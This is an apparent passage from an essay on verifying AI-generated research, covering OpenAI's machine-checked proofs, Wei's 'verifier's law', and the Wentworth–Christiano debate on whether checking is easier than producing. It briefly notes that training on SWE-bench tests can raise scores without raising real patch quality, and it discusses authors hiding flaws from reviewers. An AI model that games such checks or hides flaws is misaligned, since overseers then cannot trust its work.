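The committee at first released the code but kept the written proof private. Woit reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication. Mathematicians quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* warned that this secrecy makes needless errors more likely. Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof from it.

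The committee later published the written proof, along with assessments of two further results. Woit calls both results highly incomplete in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. OpenAI had described one of them as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, but Woit objects that the construction lacks a Higgs field, an essential part of that model. Experts have to compare a theorem with its press release, because a proof checker doesn't.

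Experts may also accept a theorem before they understand why it is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that starts where one of his papers left off. He presumes the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest the argument.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Delegating work to AI is more attractive if people can check the result with less effort than it would take to produce it. Wei gives sudoku as an example, since a puzzle may take a long time to solve but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. He proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help:

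- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Software can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that jobs are easier to automate when the work is easier to verify.

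The machine-checked theorems of 2026 fit this prediction well. METR's results show how much depends on the fourth condition. SWE-bench tests can run quickly and in bulk, but their results often differ from maintainers' judgments. Training on such tests can therefore raise scores faster than it raises the share of patches maintainers would accept.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the general claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. He thinks the intuition comes largely from NP, a class of problems defined as those whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

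Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies that people who delegate work don't have to accept every kind of solution. If it isn't clear that a program will stop, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one. He also draws on everyday experience, where, for example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. GenCluster's gain from using a model to judge its own programs gives his view some support.

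Wentworth answers that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. Checking becomes much harder when a program must be safe on every input and its author may have hidden a flaw. Christiano accepts that it is harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. But he argues that once someone finds a flaw, others can usually confirm it easily, so people could have AI systems look for flaws in each other's work.

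Each of them is right about a different part of sorting. A typical algorithm needs about 20 million comparisons to sort a million numbers. Checking the result takes 999,999 comparisons to confirm the order, plus a count to confirm that every number is still there. Wentworth's objection applies to checking the program itself, since proving that it sorts every possible list correctly can take longer than writing it. A developer can avoid needing that proof by checking each output as the program produces it.

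A security review is more difficult because the reviewer has to rule out every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that was missed. A developer can often confirm a reported vulnerability by running the attack. But a reviewer who finds each flaw 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of finding all ten flaws in a program. Adding a second such reviewer whose mistakes are independent raises this to 66%, and the gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same flaws.

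Mathematical papers offer some evidence for both sides. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a tool that uses leading models to review papers. OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed the mistakes, as Christiano would expect. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of them, although the main conclusions still held after correction. But a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that there are none. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with a repaired proof, and OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it.

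Reviewers can check some parts of a research plan quickly. Suppose a plan will test whether a diet lowers the rate of a disease from 10% to 8%, with 200 people in each group. A statistician can calculate in minutes that a reliable test needs about 3,200 people per group, which supports Christiano's view that flaws are often easy to confirm. But it may take years to find out whether the diet works, and Wei uses diets as an example of ideas that are easier to propose than to verify. Experts may also disagree about whether the question deserves the money, even when they know all the relevant facts.

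In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

The reviewers reached a verdict on those papers, so the work could be assessed, just not with a cheap automatic check. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* warns against grouping all hard-to-verify tasks together, and a response to it suggests that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest. Paying for more expert reviews could help to train and select better research papers, but it would not settle which of two sound research plans a laboratory should fund if the experts disagree about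 which question matters more.
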